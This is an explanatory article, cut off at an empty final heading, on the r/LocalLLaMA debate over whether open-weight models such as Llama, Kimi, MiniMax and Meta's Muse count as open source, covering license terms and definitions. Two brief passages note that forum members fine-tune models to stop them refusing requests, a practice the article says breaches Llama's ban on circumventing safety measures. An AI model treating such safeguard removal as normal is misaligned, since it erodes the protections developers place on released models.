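# The r/LocalLLaMA debate over open-source and open-weight AI licensing

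## What is released with a model, and who is arguing

r/LocalLLaMA is a forum on Reddit for people who run AI language models on their own computers instead of paying a company for access over the internet. Since 2023 its members have argued over which of those models deserve the name "open source". The models they run are open-weight models, which means that anyone can download the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to run. Many developers attach a license that forbids some uses, though, and most keep the training data to themselves. Members disagree about whether either of those facts should cost a model the name.

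### The parts of a model

A language model's architecture is a plan for the arithmetic that turns text into a guess at the next word. The plan contains billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. Training code runs a huge amount of text, the training data, through this arithmetic and adjusts the numbers after each batch to improve the guesses. The final numbers are the weights. A much shorter program, the inference code, loads the weights and does the arithmetic on whatever a user types. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, counts the architecture, weights and inference code as the model itself, but not the training code and training data used to make it.

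Inference code is useless without weights, but it is also the easiest part to replace, because outsiders who know the architecture can write their own. The programmer Georgi Gerganov did so with llama.cpp soon after Meta released its first LLaMA model in early 2023. Willison (2026) recounts in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* that llama.cpp made it possible that March to run a language model on consumer hardware. Gerganov used quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, but about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

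Members use a model's weights for almost everything they do with it, and none of the uses described here required the original training data. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), the main study of the forum, quotes members who run models at home because a company's updates kept breaking their work, or because they handle therapy patients' conversations and cannot send them to a third party. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) at home cost $20 in electricity, against $400 from the cheapest online provider. Having the weights also lets members fine-tune a model, which means training the finished model further on a small amount of new data. A member who had fine-tuned a model called WizardVicunaLM lacked the hardware to do the same at larger sizes, so other members donated computing power and produced versions with 7, 13 and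 30 billion weights. Others fine-tune models to stop them refusing requests.

Hardware limits how useful a downloaded model is. In *Are local LLMs worth it?*, Hegghammer (2026) describes spending £1,500 on two used graphics cards with a combined 48 gigabytes of memory. In October 2026, the strongest model the cards could run at a decent speed had 27 billion weights. Hegghammer rates that model above any ChatGPT model from before 2025, but estimates that a machine able to run the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, would cost £30,000 to £40,000.

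A reader can use the training code to check how the developer trained the model and to try the method on different text. The training data shows what the model learned from, so a reader can search it for biased material or copyrighted books. Someone with both, and enough computing power, can rebuild the model from scratch or build a different version. A model released with its weights, training code and training data is fully open. Such models are rare among the most capable ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites a Swiss public consortium that published all three parts for a national model. Mozilla also checked sixteen notable open releases for the report and found that none came with the description of training data that the OSI wants.

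### What open source means for software

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the file that a computer runs. A binary is very hard for a person to read or alter. Someone with the source code can change a line and compile it again, usually in minutes and at negligible cost, so access to the source largely determines who can modify a program.

The free software movement grew up in the 1980s in reaction to companies that kept theirs secret. The term "open source" came later, as Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, recount, from people who wanted to keep the movement's practices and drop the politics that put businesses off. The OSI dates from 1998. The two movements differ in philosophy but share a core, which the Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* sets out as four freedoms:

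- to run the program for any purpose
- to study how it works and change it
- to redistribute copies
- to distribute copies of one's changed versions

People usually shorten these to use, study, modify and share. They do not concern price, so a program that costs nothing but bars commercial use is not free software in this sense. The second and fourth freedoms require access to the source code.

The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Definition* (2006), or OSD, turns the same ideas into ten criteria for licenses, three of which matter most in arguments about AI. Criterion 2 requires source code, which it defines as the "preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Criterion 5 bars licenses from discriminating against any person or group. Criterion 6 bars them from discriminating against fields of endeavor, so a license may not forbid using a program in a business or for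 genetic research. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* explains that criterion 5 forbids locking anybody out because open source gains most when the widest range of people can contribute.

Criterion 2 concerns what the developer hands over, while criteria 5 and 6 concern the terms on which others may use it. A developer can pass either test and fail the other. Programmers have long called code "source available" when anyone may read it but its license withholds some of the freedoms.

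Weights fit the first test badly. Paris and colleagues point out that weights are themselves the product of code and data, which makes an AI system unlike ordinary software. A machine produces weights from other material, as a compiler produces a binary. Yet people who want to change a model rarely go back to that material. They fine-tune the weights instead, while hardly anyone changes a program by editing its binary. The phrase "preferred form" can therefore support either side. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, of October 2024, takes a middle position, requiring a description of the training data but not treating the data as source code.

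### The forum and the study of it

r/LocalLLaMA took its name from Meta's model and outgrew it. Members now discuss any model they can run at home, and by April 2025 the forum ranked in the top 1% of Reddit by size. Hobbyists post there alongside people who build models for a living. Its comments carry weight outside, too: the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in 2023 of trusting only two sources on how good a language model is, and one of them was the r/LocalLLaMA comments section.

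Lee and colleagues, all at the University of Texas at Austin, collected the forum's posts from March 10, 2023 to January 30, 2025. After they removed bots, deleted items and one-word replies, 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments remained. This was too many to read, so they used topic modeling, in which software groups posts with similar content, and got 56 topics. The team kept the 23 topics relevant to its questions, added some threads that the software had failed to sort, and drew its sample from the posts with the most comments. Of these, 55 dealt with openness and the reasons for adopting open models, and 79 with how members build things together. The first author read the sample and labeled passages by theme. The rest of the team discussed the labels at regular meetings, but no second person coded the same material, so there is no measure of how far another reader would have agreed.

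In an appendix, Lee and colleagues count the passages under each label. They put 58 under "terminological rigor", for comments from members who insisted on a proper meaning of open source, and 32 under "openness pragmatism", for comments from members who cared more about what a release is good for. Regulation had 85, which suggests that many members worried more about the future of downloadable models than about what to call them. They feared that safety laws would make it impossible to publish weights, and cited SB 1047, a California bill that they read as requiring a "kill switch", which no developer could build into a file that strangers had already downloaded.

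The study's working notes show that both categories contain mixed views, so 58 against 32 should not be read as a score. Under *Terminological Rigor*, the notes list 13 passages in which commenters argue that weights alone do not make a model open source, and 8 in which they complain of dishonest marketing, which critics call open-washing. In another 7 they argue that a model must be replicable, and in 7 more that it needs an open-source license. But the same heading also covers 3 passages arguing that inference code is all the source anyone needs, and a few unrelated to the name, such as remarks on OpenAI's programming interface becoming a standard. Most entries under *Openness Pragmatism* fit the label, arguing that open weights are better than nothing (8), that weights are worth more than training data (6), or that the whole argument is pedantic (6). However, one commenter there argues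 that open source has never required datasets or documentation, which is a strict claim about the definition rather than a pragmatic one.

The counts can't be treated as a poll for other reasons too. They tally passages, not people, and come from threads that the researchers chose for relevance and length of discussion. The sample includes 5,647 users, about 9% of everyone who commented in the period, and half of them commented only once. Reddit's users skew young and male, and 99% of this forum's participants display no label that might show what they do. The paper also gives its sample size first as 134 posts and 2,270 comments and then as 124 posts and 14,813 comments. The larger comment count may cover every comment under the posts and the smaller one only those that the first author coded, but Lee and colleagues do not explain the difference, and this reading would still leave ten posts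 unaccounted for. The data ends two months before Meta released Llama 4, so it cannot show what members thought of that model or of anything since.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the forum takes a pragmatic view of openness, judging it by what a release lets people do. The passages about the name support this only weakly, since more of them use the term strictly than loosely. The other topics members discuss are better evidence. The largest single label in that appendix, with 219 passages, is for building tools on top of open models. Members can also define open source strictly while being relaxed about a model's license. One member quoted in the working notes maintained that "Meta is not open source", but called its license "very permissive" and doubted that anyone serious held its restrictions against the company.

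### Three views

Under the replicability view, a model is open source only if others can rebuild it from published data and code. One member who works as a researcher wrote, "You are not OS unless you are completely replicable." The argument appeals to science as much as to software, because people outside the company have to take a result on trust if they can't reproduce it.

On the license view, a model is open source if what the developer released carries an open-source license, with or without the training data. Defenders of this view compare weights to the icons in an ordinary program. They argue that users may replace the icons with their own, but that no definition of open source has ever required the author to make them rebuildable. One defender counts some Mistral and Qwen models (Apache-2.0 license) and Microsoft's Phi (MIT license) as "100% open source", but excludes Llama, whose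 license restricts some users and uses.

Pragmatists think that what people can do with a release matters more than its label. One described the source of a language model as "economically useless" because hardly anyone could afford to retrain from it, whereas a hobbyist can adapt the weights at home. Others add that Meta owed the forum nothing, and that scolding companies for partial releases may lead to fewer of them.

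Lee and colleagues call the first two groups "purists" because both want to protect the established meaning of open source. Members did not choose that label, and it hides a disagreement between them. If a company publishes weights under Apache-2.0 but keeps its data secret, the model counts as open source under the license view but not under the replicability view. If a company instead publishes its data, code and weights but forbids military use, the opposite may well be true. Llama fails both tests. That is probably why the dispute could look like a simple one between people who cared about the definition and people who did not when Llama dominated the forum.

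## Whether Llama's license terms rule out the name "open source"

Meta has restricted the use of every Llama model, but the restrictions have varied. It released the first LLaMA in February 2023 for research only, according to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*. That July, it released Llama 2 under a custom "community license" that allows most commercial use but forbids some uses. Every later Llama came with a new version of this license. The table lists each restriction with the criterion of the Open Source Definition (OSD) that it fails, either criterion 5 (no discrimination against persons or groups) or criterion 6 (no discrimination against fields of endeavor).

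| Restriction | Models | OSD criterion it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No commercial use | LLaMA | 6 |
| Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Llama 2 to Llama 4 | 5 |
| No using outputs to improve other language models | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 6 |
| Acceptable-use policy | Llama 2 to Llama 4 | 6 |
| No rights to multimodal models for people and companies in the EU | Llama 3.2 to Llama 4 | 5 |
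| "Built with Llama" badge, and "Llama" in the names of derived models | Llama 3 to Llama 4 | neither |

### How the terms changed

Every revision of the license since Llama 2 has kept the user threshold. A company whose products had more than 700 million users in the month before a version came out must ask Meta for a license, which Meta can refuse for any reason. Fortune (2023) reported the clause at Llama 2's launch and interpreted it as an attempt to lock out rivals. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) keeps the same test. The count includes users of all the company's and its affiliates' products, including those that don't involve AI. But the test applies only on the release date, so a company that grows past 700 million users later keeps its rights to that version.

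The rule on outputs changed most. Developers often have a strong model write thousands of examples and then train a smaller model on them. Meta's Llama 2 license forbade this unless the smaller model was a Llama 2 derivative, and Llama 3 had a similar ban. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* compares the licenses side by side and shows that Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Meta now requires anyone who trains a model on Llama's outputs and distributes it to put "Llama" at the start of its name, even if the new model contains none of Meta's weights. If a second company adopted the same rule for its own name, nobody could distribute a model trained on both companies' outputs without breaking one of the rules.

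Products built on Llama must also display the words "Built with Llama". Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that the first few sentences of an "about" page are visible enough, but a footnote on the last page of a four-page article is not. The OSI does not mention the display requirement or the naming requirement in either of its statements on Llama.

The exclusion of Europeans began with Llama 3.2. A clause at the end of Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) withholds rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from anyone who lives in the European Union and any company with its main place of business there. The Llama 4 models Meta released are all multimodal, so the exclusion covers all of them. People in the EU may still use a finished product that someone else has built on one.

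### The verdicts and Meta's defense

In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, its 2023 statement on Llama 2, the OSI argued that the user threshold and the acceptable-use policy keep the license from being open source. The OSI welcomed the release and did not dispute Meta's right to restrict competitors. It objected to the name "open source" because Meta was offering "resources available to some users under some conditions".

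In January 2025 the Free Software Foundation (FSF) reached the same conclusion about Llama 3.1. Slashdot's *FSF* (2025) quotes the FSF's advice against using the license or any software released under it. The FSF's main complaint was that the license gives Meta powers over conduct that only elected legislatures should have.

The OSI endorsed that finding in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, also in 2025, and added that the problem was clear without its new Open Source AI Definition. Some critics had blamed that definition for the confusion over Llama, and the OSI replied that its dispute with Meta predated the definition. So the case against Llama's license does not depend on whether training data counts as source code. However, the statement overstates the newer licenses' restriction by saying that it bars everyone in the EU from using the model. The restriction does not cover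 text-only models or users of finished products.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the name at the launch of Llama 2 by arguing that open source drives innovation because it lets many more developers build with a new technology. Llama did let more developers build, and a member of r/LocalLLaMA credited it with making several later models and companies possible. But this argument supports releasing the weights, whatever Meta calls them. Meta words its own documents more carefully than its marketing. When its FAQ addresses whether Llama models are open source, Meta answers that they come under a "bespoke commercial license", without saying yes or no. In the Llama 4 license, Meta calls the model "proprietary".

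Members who side with Meta have a better argument, which is that nobody owns the term. One wrote that "open source" means whatever most people think it means, and another saw the OSI as a group trying to claim ownership of the definition. A third replied that the OSI owns the trademark, but the OSI tried to register "open source" in the late 1990s and failed. Meta was therefore free to use the term, and the OSI could only object. Still, programmers trusted the term because for 25 years it had meant they could use a program for any purpose, and Meta benefited from that trust while granting fewer rights.

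### Four users under the Llama 4 license

A hobbyist in the United States can download Llama 4, run it at home and fine-tune it for free. Sharing the result requires attaching Meta's license and a copyright notice, displaying the "Built with Llama" badge and starting the model's name with "Llama". These conditions are easy to meet, but many r/LocalLLaMA users fine-tune models to stop them refusing requests, and the acceptable-use policy forbids any action to "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". On a plain reading, this kind of fine-tuning breaches the license. Meta could then terminate the license, and the user would have to delete the model.

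A start-up in Texas with 50,000 customers can build a paid product on the same terms. If it reached 700 million users by 2030, it would keep its rights to Llama 4 but need permission for any Llama released after that. Selling the company could be awkward, because the license is non-transferable and the buyer might have been above the threshold in 2025. The start-up's line of business matters more than its size. If it sells software for running power stations, it is not allowed to use Llama for that work.

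A social network that had 900 million users in March 2025 has no rights under the license until Meta grants them, even for internal research, though it may use Llama inside a finished product that it gets from a licensee. This restriction applies to the company, and an employee who downloads the model privately is a separate licensee. Stephen O'Grady, a licensing expert quoted in Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source*, therefore exaggerated the clause a little in his well-known comparison, which asked readers to imagine that Linux was open source "unless you worked at Facebook".

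A software firm in Munich, whatever its size, has no license for Llama 4. An American competitor has one. Meta confirms in its FAQ that the competitor may sell a Llama product to customers in Munich and have developers in a Munich office build it. Those developers may use the model at work but not for their own projects at home. The Munich firm could use Llama 3.1 instead, which predates the exclusion.

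### "Only a handful of companies"

The forum's usual reply to the OSI is that the restrictions hardly affect anyone. One member called them "almost non-existent", since they begin at 700 million users and only a few companies have that many. Another accepted that Llama is not open source but pointed out that ordinary people and nearly all companies can use it commercially. They are right about the threshold, which was also the most famous restriction in 2023, when the argument developed.

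The reply never described the whole license, and it has become less accurate since. Llama 2 came with an acceptable-use policy that applied to everyone, and with the ban on training other models, which affected the kind of small developer who posts on the forum. Llama 3.2 then excluded the European Union, with its population of about 450 million, from its multimodal models. Under Llama 4's license, someone in France who wants to run the model at home has fewer rights than a large American bank.

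The reply also doesn't address the purpose of the "open source" label, which is to let developers use a program without first working out whether they belong to the excluded group. One member made this point by comparing Llama to "free beer" that turns out to be free only for the first sip. The member argued that companies that trust the label could break the license without knowing it and get sued.

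That risk is real but easy to overstate. Any company that downloads the model directly has to accept the license, and one with a legal department will probably read it. Meta is also unlikely to start with a lawsuit when it can terminate the license. The danger is greater for a developer who picks up someone else's fine-tuned version and sees only the word "open" in its description. That developer must still display Meta's badge and follow the policy, and under the Llama 4 license must also cover Meta's costs if a third party makes a claim over the developer's use of the model. This will rarely matter to a hobbyist, but the strict members have in mind a company about to ship a product, for which losing the right to use the model could be expensive.

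### The acceptable-use policy

People defend acceptable-use policies on moral grounds, but hardly anyone defends the user threshold that way. Llama 4's policy forbids crimes such as fraud and terrorism, but also many lawful activities, including military work, work in the nuclear industry, and the operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technology or heavy machinery. Meta confirms in its FAQ that, for example, an electric company may not use the model to help manage a city's grid.

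Developers add these clauses because they can't recall a model once strangers have copied it, and a license is one of the few means of control they have left. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) looked at about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found that nearly 650,000 had a license. Of these, 12.1% had a license with rules on behavior and 61.5% had an ordinary open source license. The team also ran a website that helps developers write such rules. In its first 14 months, people used it to make 308 licenses, most often adding clauses on deception, lawbreaking and malware. Commenters on Slashdot suggested that Meta's motive is to protect itself from lawsuits. If someone uses Llama to harass a person, the victim may sue Meta because Meta has money, and the policy lets Meta answer that it never authorized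 the use. Another commenter objected that other clauses in the license already protect Meta from such claims.

The OSD forbids such restrictions because nobody can tell in advance what a program will be good for. The OSI gives the example of Linux, which ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets. It also points out that Llama 2's policy ruled out work with controlled substances, which might include useful medical research. Even requiring users to obey the law causes problems, since laws differ between countries and some are unjust. Meta invites people to request exceptions and promises to consider them case by case. That may satisfy a university, but an open source license is meant to let people use software without asking permission.

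It is much less clear whether the clauses prevent any harm. Meta acknowledges in the FAQ that it cannot see what people do with a downloaded model. McDuff and colleagues, who favor behavioral clauses, concede that tools for detecting violations are "severely lacking" and that courts have not tested the clauses. They hope that watermarks in a model's outputs will eventually help. For now, a scammer can ignore the policy at little risk, while the electric company, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, will obey it. The policy therefore probably restrains legitimate users more than dangerous ones. Unlike a permissive license, though, it does give Meta grounds to act against a company that openly misuses Llama.

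Many forum members reject such policies on principle. "Open source doesn't place restrictions on how you can use the software," one wrote. A Slashdot commenter who follows Reddit's AI forums described people who refuse even to test a model under a license like Llama 3.1's, though this is one person's impression. Another warned that Meta could rewrite the policy at any time. The license allows this because it refers users to a web page rather than a dated text.

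### What the label is worth under the EU AI Act

The name can also have legal value in Europe. The EU AI Act excuses developers who publish a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source license from some duties, mainly writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data, and the exemption does not apply to the most powerful models, which the Act classes as a systemic risk. A commenter on the OSI's forum argues in *Case-in-Point* that this exemption is the real reason Meta wanted the label, since the term means little to the general public. The commenter infers this from the timing of Meta's lobbying and offers no direct evidence. Llama does not qualify under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which deny the exemption to licenses with restrictions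 triggered by a user threshold, such as Llama's 700-million clause. The Commission is more lenient than the OSI about acceptable-use rules and allows narrow, proportionate ones that protect public safety or fundamental rights.

### Meta's releases in late 2026

Meta has since moved to a new model family, Muse, and no longer uses one license for everything. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under Apache-2.0 (Meta, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, 2026). In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the "clean" license after Llama's "janky" ones. In *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, Saini (2026) describes the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese rivals.

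The larger Muse Spark Open followed on October 15, with 816 billion weights and a new custom license. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that developers may adapt the model or put it in their own software for free, but a company that sells access to it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. Products must carry a badge, and military and critical-infrastructure uses remain forbidden. The new threshold is far lower than the old one, but it affects companies that host the model, not those that merely have many users. The license still fails criterion 6. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

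In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta also switched to "open-weight", the term some forum members had recommended for Llama, and promised free use to "many developers" rather than to all. The dispute over Glimmer is different. Amanda Brock, who runs the British industry group OpenUK, told an interviewer that Glimmer has a true open source license but is not fully open source, because Meta released the weights without the training data and code.

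## Apache-2.0 and MIT as the standard, and licenses that modify them

When forum members object to a custom license, they usually compare it with Apache-2.0 or MIT. The OSI approves both, and programmers used them for ordinary software for many years before anyone applied them to a language model.

### What the two licenses allow and require

The MIT license fits on half a page. Anyone who obtains a copy of the licensed work may use, change, publish, sublicense and sell it for any purpose. The developer gives no warranty and accepts no liability. The only condition is that every copy must include the copyright notice and the license text. A company that runs an MIT-licensed model on its own servers and sells access to it doesn't give customers a copy, so it doesn't have to tell them whose model it is.

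Apache-2.0 grants the same freedoms as the MIT license in more detail. People who pass on a copy must include the license, keep existing notices and mark any files they have changed. The main addition concerns patents, which the MIT license does not mention. Each contributor licenses any of their patents that their contribution would otherwise infringe. A user who sues, claiming that the work infringes a patent, loses that patent license. Patent holders who have not contributed can still sue. Apache-2.0 does not grant the right to use the developer's trademarks, except to describe where the work came from.

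Apache-2.0 and MIT appeal to people running models at home because there is nothing to check. Users' rights don't depend on where they live or whether a hobby starts to earn money. People who fine-tune models can choose the name and license for the result, and they can combine two models without worrying about conflicting terms. Companies gain the most, since their lawyers already know both licenses. A user quoted below, angry about a custom license, argued that nothing is open source if shipping a product takes a lawyer. Apache-2.0 is also expressly irrevocable. A developer can choose worse terms for the next model but can't revoke the old model's license, whereas Meta can end a Llama license if the user breaches its acceptable-use policy.

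### From Falcon to gpt-oss

Falcon 40B was an early test of how much this mattered. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research body in Abu Dhabi, released it in spring 2023 and at first wanted a 10 percent "authorization fee" from anyone whose commercial use earned more than $1 million, according to *Falcon Ascends*. TII soon dropped the fee and announced the move to Apache-2.0 in *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (May 31, 2023). It also advertised the license's patent grant, but overstated its scope by promising access to "any patent covered by the software". Falcon then led Hugging Face's ranking of open models, ahead of LLaMA, which nobody could use commercially.

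TII went back to custom terms in September with the much larger Falcon 180B. Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023) describes a license based on Apache-2.0 with two additions: a list of forbidden uses and a requirement that companies get TII's permission before selling hosted access to the model. Companies could still build the model into their own products. Open Future, a European think tank, thought the hosting rule barely affected researchers and amateurs but objected that calling such releases open dilutes the standard. It also suspected that the rule protected Amazon, whose cloud TII had used to train the model, but had no information about any agreement between them.

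Other developers made permissive licenses normal. The French company Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, under Apache-2.0 in September 2023. Alibaba used Apache-2.0 for most of its Qwen2.5 models in 2024 but kept a custom license with a user threshold for the largest. It then released the whole Qwen3 family under Apache-2.0 in April 2025. DeepSeek published the weights of V3 in December 2024 under a custom license that forbade some uses. A month later it released R1 under MIT and expressly allowed people to train other models on its outputs. OpenAI chose Apache-2.0 for gpt-oss, its two open-weight models of August 2025. None of these companies published the full training data, so their releases can count as open source only under the license view.

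### Kimi K2.5's added clause

A modified MIT license keeps the MIT text and adds a condition. The Chinese company Moonshot AI wrote one for Kimi K2 in July 2025, and MiniMax, another Chinese company, also called some of its licenses "modified MIT". The additions have since grown, and the two newest licenses in the table no longer use the MIT name.

| Model (all 2026) | Who must display the model's name | Who needs the developer's permission |
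|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Nobody |
| MiniMax M2.7 | All commercial users | All commercial users |
| MiniMax M3 | All commercial users | Commercial users whose products earn over $20 million a year |
| Kimi K3 | Same as Kimi K2.5 | Companies that sell access to models and have over $20 million in yearly revenue |

ScanCode LicenseDB's *Modified MIT License* reproduces the Kimi K2 license text, which states the display requirement in a single sentence at the end. A comment under *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model* quotes the same sentence with the new model's name.

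Even on the license view, it is a close call whether Kimi K2.5 still qualifies as "open source". Anyone may still use the model for any purpose, and the OSI has approved the Common Public Attribution License, which requires users to display the original developer's name. But Moonshot imposes its requirement only on large businesses, which is hard to reconcile with the OSD's ban on discriminating between groups. The OSD also requires licenses to be technology-neutral, and a product can display a name "on the user interface" only if it has one.

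### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor, an American company that sells a popular AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 on March 19, 2026, and presented it as its own. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that within hours a developer known as Fynn intercepted the tool's network traffic and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes co-founder Aman Sanger calling it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start.

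Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. That share doesn't affect the license, which covers "any derivative works". The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the model's size as 1.04 trillion weights, with 32 billion active at a time, and VentureBeat gives practically the same figures for Kimi K2.5. Cursor was also large enough for the clause to apply, since it had announced in November 2025 that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion, or over $80 million a month. On the published text alone, Cursor should have displayed "Kimi K2.5" prominently in its product.

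The public license may not have governed Cursor's use of the model. Moonshot announced that Cursor had used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorized commercial partnership. A copyright owner can give one customer different terms, and a user who later discussed the case on Hugging Face assumed that Fireworks's agreement had replaced the public license. VentureBeat was less sure that Cursor had met the attribution requirement. Outsiders can't settle this because the companies did not publish their contract. But Moonshot was the party with a right to complain, and it congratulated Cursor.

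An unmodified MIT license would have raised no legal question, because Cursor sold access to the model and did not distribute copies. Critics would still have had reason to complain that Cursor let customers believe it had built the model from scratch. The added clause was meant to make disclosing the model's origin a legal duty, but the first prominent case showed that a private agreement can easily make it unclear whether that duty applies.

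### Kimi K3 and the return of the hosting rule

Moonshot AI included a version of this arrangement in its next license, for *Kimi-K3*, released in July 2026. It waives the display requirement for anyone who uses the model through a "certified inference partner". The license also has a rule much like Falcon 180B's. A business that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together took in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Use inside a company is exempt, and a product that only builds the model into particular features does not count as selling access.

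Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. It explains the rule as a way for Moonshot to get a share of the income that hosting companies earn from its work. It also sees a risk for Moonshot, because the US government might struggle to stop Americans from downloading a free file from China but has clearer powers to block a contract with a Chinese company.

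Some users on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page denied that K3 was even open-weight. One argued that no company could use it without permission, because a business with less than $20 million in revenue could not afford the hardware, which the user put at around $1 million. The user overlooked the exemption for internal use. The same user's prediction that hosts would compete little on price was better supported. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies offering the model, most of them at Moonshot's own price, but the weights had only just come out, so prices had not had time to fall.

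### MiniMax M2.7

MiniMax had already annoyed some users over the name of a license. When it released M2 in late 2025, it labeled the model MIT, and the user CyborgPaloma congratulated the company on a "MASSIVE victory" in *YES!!*. MiniMax later changed the label to "modified-mit" in *Update LICENSE*, an edit by rogeryoungh. CyborgPaloma came back to object that MiniMax had switched without telling anyone and that the model no longer counted as open source, adding that the limits on rich companies were not the problem.

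The change with M2.7 was much bigger. NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* (2026) dates the release to April 11 and lists the license as "Modified MIT", but the text allowed only non-commercial use unless MiniMax gave written permission. Commercial use included any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation", such as selling products that rely on the model or deploying fine-tuned versions for a commercial purpose. An appendix prohibited military use and several kinds of harmful content for all users.

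MiniMax probably edited the license twice, which would explain why accounts of when it changed seem to conflict. A user on MiniMax's Hugging Face page linked to an entry in the repository's history with milder terms, dated about six hours before the public release. Another user, in the thread *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)*, also read the history as showing a last-minute replacement. If they are right, the public never received M2.7 under the milder terms, so nobody lost a right they had been granted. The second edit came after the complaints, when MiniMax added a clause on permitted free uses, according to Old Zhang's AI Learning in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*. ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* (2026) preserves this version, which expressly allows personal use, including coding on one's own machine,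 and non-commercial research.

The users' most practical question was whether they could write commercial software with a copy of M2.7 running at home. One went too far in warning that even a weekend bug fix for Linux would put "illegal code" into a system that companies everywhere use. The license restricts how people use the model but contains no claim to own what it produces, and a hobbyist fixing a driver is not primarily after money. The risk is greater for a freelance programmer, who is primarily after money, because the added clause permits "development of applications" only as an example of personal use and so does not clearly cover paid work.

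Ryan Lee, who runs MiniMax's developer relations, told critics that hosting companies had been serving damaged versions of its models, for instance by quantizing them too aggressively, and that customers blamed MiniMax for the results. Lee agreed that the license should not have been called modified MIT and said that the name had already been changed. Lee added that some colleagues had opposed releasing the weights at all, and that if an imperfect attempt at openness met with "mass backlash", they would point to the thread the next time Lee argued for a release.

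Several users replied that MiniMax should use its trademark, not its license, to protect its reputation from bad hosting. It could let only hosts that met a quality standard use the MiniMax name. This is a good suggestion, since even Apache-2.0 leaves trademark rights with the developer. However, a host can usually still say truthfully which model it runs, and enforcing the trademark would bring MiniMax no income from the hosts that serve its models well. Users also challenged Ryan Lee's statement that personal use came with "no strings attached", since the notice requirement and the prohibited uses applied to everyone. One added that a promise from an employee whose colleagues disagreed was no substitute for a clear license.

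MiniMax relaxed the terms for its next model, M3. Its license requires a business whose products earn $20 million a year or less only to display "Built with MiniMax M3" and email MiniMax once. Larger businesses still need permission, and the prohibited uses remain. Users on MiniMax's discussion page thanked Ryan Lee for listening, although one complained that the definition of commercial use was as vague as before. The license still fails the OSD because of both its revenue threshold and its ban on military use.

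### Whether users should be grateful

M2.7 drew the same defense of partial openness that forum members had made for Meta. One person on MiniMax's Hugging Face page described the model as worth millions of dollars and free for research, and accused the critics of "complaining about the packaging". But in MiniMax's list of discussions, a thread calling the company liars had drawn 40 reactions, while one thanking it for "making this open source" had 22. Hugging Face users may not share r/LocalLLaMA's views.

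The defense has some merit. MiniMax had no obligation to publish anything, and a hobbyist with M2.7's weights is better off than one without them. Ryan Lee's point about internal politics is also more specific than a general appeal to be nice, because somebody inside a company has to argue for each release, and public anger can make that person's job harder.

The critics replied that they objected not to proprietary models, but to a company advertising one as open source. Someone can be grateful for the weights and still want an accurate label, which the company can easily correct. Moonshot's handling of K3 supports this. Willison, who dislikes the license, credited the company with consistently writing "open weight" and never "open source". Users still argued about K3's terms, but they could not accuse Moonshot of mislabeling them.

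MiniMax released M3's weights after the protests, on better terms, and users credited the feedback. This outcome also counts against the warning about backlash, though it is only one case, and Ryan Lee may have won the argument despite the anger. Another commenter claimed that Google's Gemma 3 had received less attention than it deserved because of its license, and that Google moved to Apache for Gemma 4 as a result. The commenter gave no evidence for Google's motive, but developers who publish weights to get noticed have reason to care what users think of the terms. Criticism of specific clauses, which Ryan Lee had asked for, seems more likely to help than abuse.

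### Whether a license on weights binds anyone

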